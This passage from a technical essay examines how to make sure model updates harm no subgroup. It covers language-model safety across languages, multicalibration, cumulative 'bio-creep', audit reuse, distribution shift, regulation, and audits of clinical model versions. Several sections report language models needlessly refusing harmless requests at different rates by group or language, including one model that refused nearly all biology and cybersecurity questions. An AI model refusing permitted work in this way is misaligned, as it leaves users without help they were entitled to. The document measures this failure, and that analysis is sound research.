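A language model can help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. If a model starts refusing more often, it will usually do better on the first count and worse on the second, and the balance can differ between groups. In this invented example, the two groups are the same size:

| | Harmful requests that get a harmful answer | Harmless requests refused |
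|---|---|---|
| Group A, old model | 6% | 2% |
| Group A, new model | 3% | 8% |
| Group B, old model | 6% | 8% |
| Group B, new model | 9% | 2% |

Neither overall rate changes, but members of A now get four times as many needless refusals, and harmful answers in B have risen by half.

Combining the two failures into one score doesn't solve this, because the score depends on the mix of prompts. If 90% of the audit's prompts are harmful requests, A's combined failure rate falls from 5.6% to 3.5%. If only half are harmful, it rises from 4% to 5.5%. The developer should test the two rates separately, each with its own margin. In effect, this splits every group into its harmful and harmless requests and doubles the size of the family.

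Real updates can involve the same trade-off. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

A model can also do badly on both counts. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, including 125 harmless ones. Over all prompts, Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers 45.5% of the time and refused 35.3% of the time. In Punjabi, it refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts. (These figures are somewhat uncertain because the labels overlap: an appropriate refusal could count as either "safe" or "refusal".)

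An incoherent answer is a third kind of failure. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, scores safety and language quality separately, and doesn't count an answer as safe just because it is too garbled to do harm. Otherwise a model could be rated safe in a language it can barely write, and an update that improved its writing in that language would seem to make it more dangerous.

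Refusals are also harder to recognise in some languages. Vij and colleagues found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which would seem impolite. A program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" would miss many of these refusals. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a study of how models treat different users, used a keyword search but had people check a sample of 504 responses.

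### Differences between users of the same model

A single version of a model can treat groups differently. These differences show which ones a developer should include in the family of groups, but not whether an update did harm.

In the joint test, safety in other languages was usually a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points. But on privacy, the share of acceptable answers in English was about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

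*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares 14 models on 670 English prompts and on a full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 out of 1 on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 on the full set. If the full set includes the English prompts, as it appears to, Gemini averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages. DeepSeek's two models scored 0.03 higher on the full set than in English. The best models may still have small gaps between languages, because a score that rounds to 1.00 can include the equivalent of 13 failures in 2,680 answers.

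Small tests can make a gap look clearer than it is. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports no unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B to 75 English prompts, compared with 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in five other languages. By the rule of three, the English result is compatible with a true rate of up to 4%. A program translated the prompts, and a small safety classifier labelled the answers. The 24% unsafe rate for one set of Yoruba prompts is based on six answers labelled unsafe, which no Yoruba speaker checked.

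Models can needlessly refuse requests more often or less often in English than in other languages, depending on the request. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. More than 60% of the refused prompts concerned race or ethnicity. On medical questions, *HealMed* (2026) found the opposite pattern for GPT-4o, which refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine languages.

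Answer quality also varies. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi text, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that, among people who write English as a second language, grammatical mistakes had little effect on the form of the answers, but poorly organised prompts with a narrow vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses.

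Models can also respond differently depending on what users say about themselves. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes models that completed a prompt when the user was White or gave no identity, but evaded the same prompt when the user belonged to a marginalised group. Comparing refusal rates across groups mentioned in prompts needs more care, because some groups appear more often in toxic prompts, which a model should refuse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) adjusts for this difference in toxicity and finds that it had inflated some of the raw refusal rates.

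Differences between kinds of request can be much larger. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all of the firm's biology and cybersecurity questions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in its place, so Vals AI published one score that included these replacement answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Defining the loss for a no-harm test includes choosing between these two ways of scoring refusals.

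Users can also be grouped by how they reach a model. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where the model receives standing safety instructions, than through the programming interface without them. Comparable figures for users of different ages or users in distress seem scarce.

### Tests designed to cause failures

Many safety evaluations use prompts that testers wrote or selected because they were likely to cause failures. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but the resulting failure rate depends on the testers' choices. It may therefore differ from the rate among ordinary users, which depends on how often they make each kind of request.

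Suppose an update halves the failure rate on a safety test from 20% to 10%, but doubles the rate on ordinary requests from 0.01% to 0.02%. If one real request in 10,000 resembles the test prompts, the failure rate among users rises from 0.012% to 0.021%. To measure that rate for each group, the developer needs a random sample of the group's real requests, with suitable protection for users' privacy.

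A test of this kind can still support a narrower promise, that the new model fails no more often than the old one on these kinds of prompts. This holds only if the testers did not choose the prompts by looking for the old model's failures. For example, both models might fail 10% of the time on every prompt, and the testers might keep only the prompts on which the old model failed in a first run. If they reuse the answers from that run, the old model's measured failure rate is 100% and the new model's is 10%, although the two are equally safe. Running both models again on the chosen prompts would remove the bias in this example, but not if the search had found weaknesses that only the old model has.

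### What multicalibration has been used for

Most work on multicalibration for language models has dealt with whether answers are correct, not whether they are safe. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applies multicalibration to a score for how likely an answer is to be correct, using overlapping groups of prompts. This changes only the score, not the model's answers. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) extends the approach to long texts.

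*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) examined models' confidence in each language separately, using ordinary calibration rather than multicalibration. Llama 3 was well calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. Using signals from the models' intermediate layers improved calibration across languages.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* adds groups based on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Ten yes/no questions define these groups, such as whether the reasoning expresses uncertainty or treats several answers as plausible. In a test on answers from Qwen3-8B, a score already multicalibrated by topic assigned 70–80% confidence to 87 answers about computer security. The score looked accurate for these answers overall, since its average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of them were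 correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

Adding the reasoning groups lowered the score's mean squared error on all four sets of questions:

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

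The same paper includes a smaller experiment on safety. Qwen3-8B assessed stored answers from the BeaverTails dataset, and the target was a human label of "unsafe". The experiment used 15,461 cases, 4,680 of them for evaluation. Adding reasoning groups based on 15 questions lowered the mean squared error from 0.107 to 0.102. In the worst topic, however, the typical gap between predicted and actual rates rose from about 26 to 33 points. The standard errors are large enough that this rise may be due to chance, but even a 26-point gap is far too large to support a guarantee about that topic.

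A safety score of this kind could make comparisons between a model and its update more reliable. If the predicted failure probabilities average to the true failure rate in every group, separately for each model's answers, then subtracting the old model's average from the new one's gives the true change in that group. This requires only multiaccuracy, with each group treated as two groups, one for each model's answers. If the error in each average, multiplied by the group's share of cases μ(g), is at most α, then the estimated change is off by at most 2α/μ(g). For a group with 5% of cases and an α of 0.0001, that is 0.4 percentage points.

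The developer would need fresh human labels for the new model's answers, because a score adjusted on one set of answers can fail on another. When the researchers adjusted the correctness score by topic on PopQA and used it on MMLU, its mean squared error was 0.43, compared with 0.23 for the unadjusted score.

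## Keeping the guarantee over many updates and changing users

A no-harm test compares two models once, on one population. But developers release one version after another, and their users change. Losses too small to make any single update fail the test can add up, developers can learn to pass an audit set they have used before, and a result for last year's users may not hold for this year's.

### How small losses add up

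If each release may raise a group's loss by up to the margin, then after k releases

L_g(version k) ≤ L_g(version 0) + k × margin.

With a margin of one point, ten releases can in the worst case raise a group's error rate from 10% to 20%, even though each release meets the no-harm condition. If the true changes were random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of half a point, the total change after ten releases would typically be about 1.6 points in either direction. But if a developer repeatedly gives up a little accuracy to cut costs, the losses add up. A release that uses up the whole margin will rarely pass a non-inferiority test, but one that raises the error rate by 0.8 points will pass almost every time if the audit is large enough, and ten such releases would raise it by eight points.

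Comparing every release with the original version limits the total loss to one margin, but it lets a group lose its later gains. If updates have lowered a group's error rate from 10% to 5%, the next one could raise it to 11% and still pass. A better rule compares each release with the best earlier version for each group:

L_g(version k) ≤ min over j < k of L_g(version j) + margin.

No group can then fall more than one margin below its best level so far. The pointer decision list protects earlier gains in the same way. A developer who has followed this rule from the start can always keep the current version, because it already satisfies the rule.

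Nobody knows for certain which earlier version was best for each group, so the developer has to test the new version against all of them. These tests need no correction for their number, just as none is needed when every group must pass before a release. But each extra comparison makes it harder for a harmless update to pass, and the developer has to keep the old versions working to score them on new cases.

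### Simulations of bio-creep

In drug research, this gradual decline is called "bio-creep". It can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the one before. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same problem for medical classifiers. In each period, a developer proposed a new version, and an approval policy determined whether it was adopted.

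An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than five points and at least one of them rose. An approval was bad if the new version was unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. The table covers three of their scenarios:

- **Decline:** each proposal is 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures take turns. Each step looks acceptable, but every two steps lower both measures by 1.25 points.
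- **Ups and downs:** proposals improve for 15 periods, then alternately get worse and better every ten periods.
- **Growing data:** the developer refits the model as more data comes in, so most proposals are improvements.

| Policy | Decline: bad approvals | Decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: bad approvals | Ups and downs: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
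| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | not reported | not reported | 15.0 | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Test against the first version | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.3 | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Test against the last approved version | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Test against all approved versions | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% | 82.5% |

(Bad approvals are the average number in the worst stretch of 15 periods.)

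Testing only against the last approved version led to bio-creep in the first scenario, where sensitivity and specificity each fell by about seven points. Testing against the first version prevented most of that decline but allowed later versions to lose earlier gains. Of the policies that allowed updates, only the one that tested against all approved versions avoided bad approvals in both scenarios. It adopted improvements more slowly, so its average sensitivity was lower in the simulation with growing data, but all the policies that allowed updates ended within a point of each other there.

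This policy also has an error budget of 0.2 expected bad approvals in any 15 periods. Testing a candidate uses part of the budget, which the developer gets back once the test is more than 15 periods old. If the budget had to last forever, it would eventually run out and the policy would stop approving updates. Feng and colleagues ran each simulation only 50 times and measured performance for all patients together. Their framework also allows separate measures for subgroups, which a no-harm promise would need.

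### Reusing an audit set

When a developer reuses an audit set for successive releases, even a pass-or-fail result for one version can lead them to fit the next to the quirks of that set.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulates a developer who exploits this. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases, testing each at the 10% level, and went further in any direction that passed. In 75% of runs, at least one worse model passed. The area under the curve (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) appeared in the tests to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

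Using fresh data for each release prevents this overfitting, but the risk of approving a bad model still grows with the number of tests. Fifty independent tests with a 10% risk each could approve at least one bad model up to 99.5% of the time. A guarantee over a series of releases therefore also needs an error budget, which limits the total risk across them. Suppose the margin is two points, 10% of a group's cases change correctness, and a group whose overall accuracy is unchanged should pass 90% of the time. Dividing a 5% risk over 15 releases then requires about 4,000 members of the group per audit, or 60,000 in total.

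The developer can reuse one audit set if the auditor reveals very little. When the auditor reports only "pass" or "fail", the developer's next proposal can depend on the audit set only through the earlier verdicts. Over 15 rounds, this allows 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests. Dividing the 5% risk among all of them raises the requirement for a single audit to about 8,900 members, far fewer than 60,000. (The normal approximation behind this figure is less reliable at such small risks, so a cautious developer would collect more.)

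This works only if the auditor gives one verdict for all groups together. A report listing which of 100 groups had failed could take 2¹⁰⁰ different forms. The developer therefore has to use other data to find out which groups failed.

Dividing the risk equally is wasteful, because most of the 32,767 tests never take place. Feng and colleagues instead recycle the error budget, so that when a version passes, its share goes to later tests. They also propose two refinements that use the similarity between successive versions. One adjusts for the correlation between proposals tested since the last approval. In the other, the developer specifies in advance exactly how it would retrain the model without seeing any results. The more closely the real proposals resemble this plan, the less correction they need.

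In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 rounds, where most proposed updates were real improvements, equal division approved two updates on average. Recycling approved 4.5, and the refinements approved 5 and 5.5. The ranking was the same on intensive-care records, but the differences were smaller. These methods work with any valid p-value, so a developer could use them for non-inferiority tests within groups.

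### When the mix of users changes

An audit's result applies to the population its cases came from. In covariate shift, the mix of records x changes but people with the same record still have the same risk. This might happen when a clinic starts treating residents of a retirement home. In concept shift, the risk for a given record changes, perhaps because of a new treatment.

Covariate shift can invalidate a no-harm guarantee even when neither model changes. Suppose a new model's error rate is four points lower than the previous model's for the younger half of a group and four points higher for the older half. The group's overall error rate is unchanged, so the update passes. If older people later make up 80% of the group, its error rate will be 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 points higher than under the previous model. Checking older members as a separate group would have revealed the problem before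 release.

Multicalibration can provide some protection against such changes. Let w(x) be the ratio of how common a record is in the new population to how common it was in the old one. If the outcome still depends on x in the same way, then

E_new[y − p(x)] = E_old[w(x) · (y − p(x))].

A model that is multiaccurate with w as a test function therefore predicts nearly the right average in the new population, although the developer has no outcomes from it. Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability* (2022), use this to make one model serve many future populations. The usual alternative, propensity scoring, estimates w separately for each new population and reweights the old cases. Their theorem says that the model's error exceeds that of propensity scoring by at most α, plus a term for how poorly the chosen family of functions describes the real shift. (They call the condition multicalibration,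 but their main result needs only multiaccuracy.)

They tested this by predicting deaths within 15 years. They trained on one US health survey with 20,050 adults and made predictions for another with 19,738, whose participants were a different mix of ages and ethnic groups. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the true death rate, in percentage points:

| Group | True death rate | Average from first survey | Propensity scoring, fitted for each row | Random forest | Random forest after correction |
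|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Aged 18–24 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Aged 75 and over | 86.3% | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| White | 18.7% | 18.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | 8.2 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Correcting the random forest (a model made of many decision trees) reduced its error in 11 of the 12 reported groups, but increased it for people aged 75 and over. Propensity scoring was still more accurate for some groups, but it needed a new fit each time.

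The family of test functions has to suit the shift. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues predicted voting rates under artificial shifts of increasing strength. A model corrected with decision trees did well when a tree described the shift, but had considerable errors when a logistic formula did. *Multicalibration Boosting*, from 2026, gives transfer guarantees under weaker assumptions. It shows that repeated correction covers sums of the individual corrections, which can be a much larger family than the one used in each step. How well the model transfers depends on how closely this larger family can represent w.

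These results concern average predictions, not losses. To extend the no-harm bound for squared error to a new population, one can multiply both of its checks by w. If E_old[w·g·p·(p − y)] and E_old[w·g·q·(p − y)] are both at most α in absolute value, where p is the new model and q the old one, then

L_g(p) ≤ L_g(q) + 4α/μ(g),

with the losses and the group's mass measured in the new population. The developer therefore has to anticipate how w might combine with each group and with both models' predictions. No such check can cover people whose records never occurred in the old data.

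### When outcomes change

Multicalibration on old data does not protect against concept shift. Suppose patients with a certain record have a 40% risk of complications. The old model predicts 30% and the new one 40%, so the new model's squared error is 0.01 lower. A new treatment then reduces the risk to 20%. Now the new model's squared error is 0.03 higher, and no data from before the treatment could have shown this.

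*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends multicalibration to groups defined by records and outcomes together. For each anticipated population, the family must now include the ratio of how often each combination of record and outcome occurs there to how often it occurs in the original population. If the multicalibration error, measured as an average square, is at most α, then no relabelling of the model's predictions, such as replacing every 0.4 with 0.3, can lower its squared error by more than 2√α in any of those populations.

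This guarantee doesn't compare the model with its predecessor, and it can conflict with the no-harm condition. In one of the paper's examples, an input x₁ helps to cause the outcome, while x₂ is a noisy consequence of the outcome. The most accurate model uses both inputs, but the model that meets the extended condition uses only x₁. If the two noise sources are equally large, leaving out x₂ doubles the squared error on today's population. An old model that used both inputs would then be better for current users, and replacing it would break the promise to them in order to protect against a change that might never come.

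For some families, no model can meet the condition. Wu and colleagues show that if the family contains both the constant 1 and the outcome itself, only a model that predicts every outcome perfectly meets it.

Approval policies also fail when the ranking of models keeps changing. In another of the bio-creep simulations, proposed versions were worse on average but looked better at certain times. The policy that tested against all approved versions ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. Averaged over the whole simulation, the sensitivities were closer, at 68.7% and 71.2%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier error controls hold only if the data distribution stays the same.

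### Monitoring after release

Developers therefore have to keep checking a model after they release it. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend control charts, which plot a statistic over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. If outcomes such as deaths take years to observe, a hospital can chart the model's inputs in the meantime. This can reveal a change in the inputs (covariate shift) but not a change in how outcomes depend on them. Once outcomes are known, the hospital can chart the model's errors, although a rise could come from either kind of change. To tell them apart, Feng and colleagues suggest methods that compare the original model with one refitted to recent data.

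To check a no-harm promise, the developer should chart the difference between the old and new models' losses in each group, because the new model's errors may rise only because cases have become harder for both models. Measuring this difference requires running the old model in the background on at least a sample of new cases.

When no outcomes are available, a developer can try to estimate accuracy from the model's own outputs. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, do this in three steps:

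1. On labelled data, train a second model to predict whether the classifier is right, using signals such as its confidence in its answer.
2. Average these predictions over a labelled test set and over unlabelled cases from the new users.
3. Run a non-inferiority test on the two averages. The result is "suitable" if accuracy appears to have fallen by less than the margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

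The test is valid only if the second model's average prediction matches the classifier's real accuracy in both populations, or if the developer knows how far off it is and adjusts the margin. If the second model overestimates accuracy by three points for new users but is correct on the test set, a margin of two points becomes minus one, so the new users' estimated accuracy has to be at least one point higher than the test set's. The developer can't measure this error without outcomes from the new users, so Pouget and colleagues recommend regularly collecting a small labelled sample.

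Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, with a margin of zero. The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than three points, but it sometimes missed smaller falls. The experiments reused the same three classifiers and overlapping data, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The method is designed for covariate shift and average accuracy. To use it for a no-harm promise, a developer would need accurate estimates for both models within every group. Pouget and colleagues suggest multicalibration for cases where the new users are a subgroup of the original population.

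A staged release limits the damage while evidence accumulates. For example, the developer might give the new model to a random 5% of users and expand its use only if no group appears to be harmed. But evidence about small groups builds up slowly. If a group makes up 1% of users, only one case in 2,000 comes from a member who has the new model, so collecting 5,200 such cases takes 10.4 million cases overall. Giving the new model to a larger share of that group would speed this up but expose more of its members to possible harm.

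The developer should decide before release what evidence will trigger a rollback to the old model. A rollback is itself an update, and it takes away the gains of groups that the new model served better. It may also fail to help if the population has changed in a way that affects both models, so the developer should compare the two models on recent cases before rolling back.

### What regulators ask when a model changes

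The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve only "locked" medical models, which could not change without another review. Manufacturers can now submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that, once the agency has reviewed the plan, manufacturers can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one.

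The December 2024 edition of the FDA guidance divides a plan into three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and a newsletter from The FDA Group reported that the new edition removed references to Biden-era AI policy. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise this edition for manufacturers in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Their topics include checking that a change doesn't degrade performance it wasn't meant to affect, monitoring the device, setting criteria for rollback, and considering unintended bias.

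The guidance is not binding, so it doesn't require evidence by subgroup. The 2024 edition says the protocol should keep the device safe and effective "across the intended use populations". This is weaker than a no-harm condition, because a device can get worse for one group and still be effective for that group.

It is also unclear how the rules apply when someone other than the manufacturer retrains a model. In August 2026, The FDA Group reported on a petition from Mosaic Clinical Technologies about models that interpret images and text. Mosaic asked whether such a model needs FDA approval if the manufacturer expects hospitals to fine-tune it on their own data.

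The EU's AI Act is binding, and its rules on modified systems apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. Article 3 defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after such a change. For systems that continue to learn after release, it exempts changes the provider specified in advance, much as the FDA's plans do. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as hiring tools, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products.

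Unlike the FDA's guidance, the Act requires some evidence by subgroup. Annex IV requires a high-risk system's technical documentation to include the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used, and Article 11 requires providers to keep this documentation up to date. But these provisions don't require a comparison with the previous version, so a provider could report lower accuracy for a group after an update and still comply, as long as the system met the Act's other requirements.

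## What audits of retrained and deployed models have found

No public audit appears to have certified that an update left every group in a large collection of subgroups unharmed. Most audits of updated models measure gaps between groups, and a gap can narrow because the better-off group got worse. Only a few audits run two versions on the same cases. Most of these found the newer version better on average, and some published enough detail to show where it was worse.

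### Gaps between groups of patients

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) simulated retraining a model for young people with type 1 diabetes. The study used four public US datasets with 496 patients under 20 and about 11,300 patient-weeks of glucose readings. The model was a logistic regression that classified a week as high risk if it predicted more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar.

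They split each dataset by date into six batches of patients and compared four strategies. One kept the first model. The others retrained it at each step on the latest batch alone, on a random sample of past data about as large as a batch, or on all past data. Each cell in the table shows the average gap between two groups in sensitivity, followed by the average gap in the share of weeks classified as high risk, both in percentage points.

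| Groups compared by | No retraining | Latest batch | Random sample | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 / 22 | 13 / 16 | 17 / 18 | 16 / 18 |
| Age | 16 / 15 | 17 / 18 | 13 / 13 | 12 / 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 / 28 | 20 / 20 | 15 / 17 | 17 / 18 |
| Caregiver's income | 19 / 19 | 19 / 18 | 17 / 17 | 17 / 18 |

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps, but their averages only partly support this. Compared with retraining on all past data, it gave larger sensitivity gaps for age, education and income, but a smaller one for sex. Compared with not retraining, it widened the gap only for age.

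Retraining on the latest batch produced weaker and less stable models than using all past data. The area under the curve (AUC) averaged 0.60–0.61, against 0.64–0.65 with all past data. A score for how often models trained on resampled data disagree about the same case was 0.11, against 0.07–0.08. Random samples of the same size as a batch reached an AUC of 0.64–0.65, so batch size alone doesn't explain the lower AUC. Those samples probably did better because they drew weeks from many more patients than a batch, which contained about 21 on average.

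These gaps don't show whether any group lost, because they don't identify which group had the higher AUC. In the comparison by education, retraining on all past data instead of never retraining raised the average AUC from 0.59 to 0.64 and widened the gap from 0.07 to 0.10. If the average lies midway between the two groups, their AUCs were 0.555 and 0.625 without retraining and 0.59 and 0.69 with it. Both groups gained if the same one was ahead in each case, but if the order reversed, one group fell from 0.625 to 0.59.

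Bilionis and colleagues also counted flips, which are changes in a prediction for better or worse. Up to 7% of predictions flipped between successive versions. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, but the study had so few patients that the difference may reflect only a handful of children.

The researchers then let the model withhold predictions for patients who were unlike its training data. It withheld them in more than a tenth of weeks for 8.4% of lower-income patients and 5.3% of higher-income patients. A no-harm test has to assign a loss to these missing predictions, as it does to a language model's refusals.

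### Ten years of updates in veterans' hospitals

Performance gaps between groups can also change while a model stays the same. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, called this "fairness drift". Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, measured it using records of 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals.

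Researchers trained random forests on surgical operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then followed two copies of each model from 2014 to 2023. They left one copy unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever its overall calibration got worse, which happened twice for death, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia. Each quarter, they compared the models' results between men and women and between Black and White patients.

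Updating the models narrowed some accuracy gaps between groups but not others. The unchanged pneumonia model lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating it raised accuracy for both groups but didn't close the gap. The gap between men and women also grew in all three unchanged models. Updating shrank that gap nearly to its original size for readmissions and partway for deaths, but didn't change it for pneumonia.

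When the pneumonia model was left unchanged, its calibration worsened for men but not for women, so the gap between them narrowed. Updating the model improved calibration more for men, which left a larger gap in later years than not updating it. Judged by the gap alone, the update would look like a setback, but it apparently met the no-harm condition, since neither men nor women were worse off.

The clearest loss was among patients who later returned to hospital, a group defined by its outcome. The unchanged readmission model identified a growing share of these patients over the years, but the updated model identified less than the 69.4% that the original model had identified in 2013. Overall accuracy still rose because the updated model correctly classified more of the patients who didn't return, and they make up more than 90% of all patients.

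A likely reason is that readmissions became rarer. Recalibration would then have lowered the predicted risks, and more patients would have fallen below the fixed threshold of 8.8%. If so, a lower threshold could have reversed the loss. A no-harm promise that covered readmitted patients would have required the hospitals to fix the loss before release.

Even this dataset was too small for some groups. Women had about 3,700 operations per quarter and, at a death rate below 1%, fewer than 37 deaths. Native American and Alaskan Native patients had about 290 operations per quarter. Davis and colleagues therefore left out all racial groups except Black and White patients.

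### Two versions of a mammography model

Comparing two versions on the same cases gives much more direct evidence. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for Transpara, a commercial product that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. The researchers ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. These included 737 cancers that radiologists found at screening and 200 "interval" cancers, which doctors diagnosed within two years of a screening that had not found them.

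The newer version was better on average, with an AUC of 0.976 for cancers found at screening, compared with 0.949 for the older one. Larsen and colleagues also published how many cancers received the top score from only one version, which are the counts needed for a no-harm test. In the table, a version "misses" a cancer if it scores it below 10. The last column applies the formula for the non-inferiority test to each row's counts. The grades cover only invasive cancers found at screening, and grade 3 is the most aggressive.

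| Cancers | Number | Top score from old version only | Top score from new version only | Change in share missed (points) | 95% upper limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All found at screening | 737 | 11 | 58 | −6.4 | −4.6 |
| Grade 1 | 205 | 2 | 23 | −10.2 | −6.4 |
| Grade 2 | 238 | 2 | 13 | −4.6 | −2.0 |
| Grade 3 | 139 | 6 | 9 | −2.2 | +2.4 |
| Interval cancers | 200 | 24 | 23 | +0.5 | +6.1 |

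With a margin of two points, the update passes for grades 1 and 2 but is undecided for grade 3 and for interval cancers. Most of the proven gain is therefore in the least aggressive tumours. (The limits are rough where they rest on only a few changed scores.)

The interval cancers matter because human readers missed them. Of the 24 that lost their top score, both radiologists had judged 20 to be normal. The old version might have led someone to look at those again. The new version gave the top score to almost as many other interval cancers, so the total number with that score barely changed.

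Women without cancer were slightly worse off. The share who received a top score rose from 9.6% to 10.1%, which could mean more unnecessary follow-up if a hospital acts on that score.

### Replacing a sepsis alarm

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared two versions of a model that warns hospital staff of sepsis. Epic, a supplier of health-record software, released the first in 2018 and the second in 2022. Four US health systems switched their alerts to the new version and kept the old one running silently, so both versions scored each of 227,091 hospital visits.

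The new version did better at all four health systems, with AUCs of 0.82–0.92 compared with 0.65–0.84. If each health system is treated as a subgroup, this is good evidence that the new version didn't rank patients worse overall in any of them. But the live alerts may have favoured the new version, because they could prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, so this effect was probably small.

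The comparison left out one group that the update could have harmed. Epic advises against relying on the new version in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The restriction didn't apply to the old version, but the researchers removed the same patients from its results for consistency. The old version may have been of little use so soon before sepsis began, but the published comparison doesn't show whether it was.

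The main results also don't show changes among the remaining patients. Wong and colleagues set the alert thresholds so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases. Up to 40% of all sepsis cases could therefore have gone from caught to missed under the new version, with an equal number going from missed to caught.

The study's fairness audit examined the new version by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major disparities beyond those related to sepsis rates. It didn't compare the two versions within these groups, although the health systems had the data to do so. That comparison would have been imprecise for small groups, such as the 198 Asian patients with sepsis. If the two versions differed on whether they caught sepsis in 20% of these patients, the upper limit on harm would be about five percentage points above the estimate.

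### A tool that stopped using race

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines an update to UTICalc that had opposite effects on two groups of children. UTICalc calculates the risk of urinary tract infection in feverish children under two, and doctors use it to decide whether to take a urine sample with a catheter. The 2018 version used race as an input, which the 2022 version replaced with the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever.

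In a simulation of the doctors' decisions, the switch added a catheter recommendation for 27 of 112 Black children and removed it for 7. Among the 180 other children, it added the recommendation for 8 and removed it for 35. The share of children with a recommendation therefore rose 18 percentage points among Black children and fell 15 points among the others, but fell only 2.4 points overall.

These are changes in recommendations, not errors. Taking a sample helps a child who has an infection, but only causes discomfort to a child who doesn't. The new version made sensitivity more equal between the two groups. Anderson and colleagues also estimated the value of the outcomes, based largely on treatment costs, and found almost the same average for both versions (0.9504 and 0.9499 out of 1).

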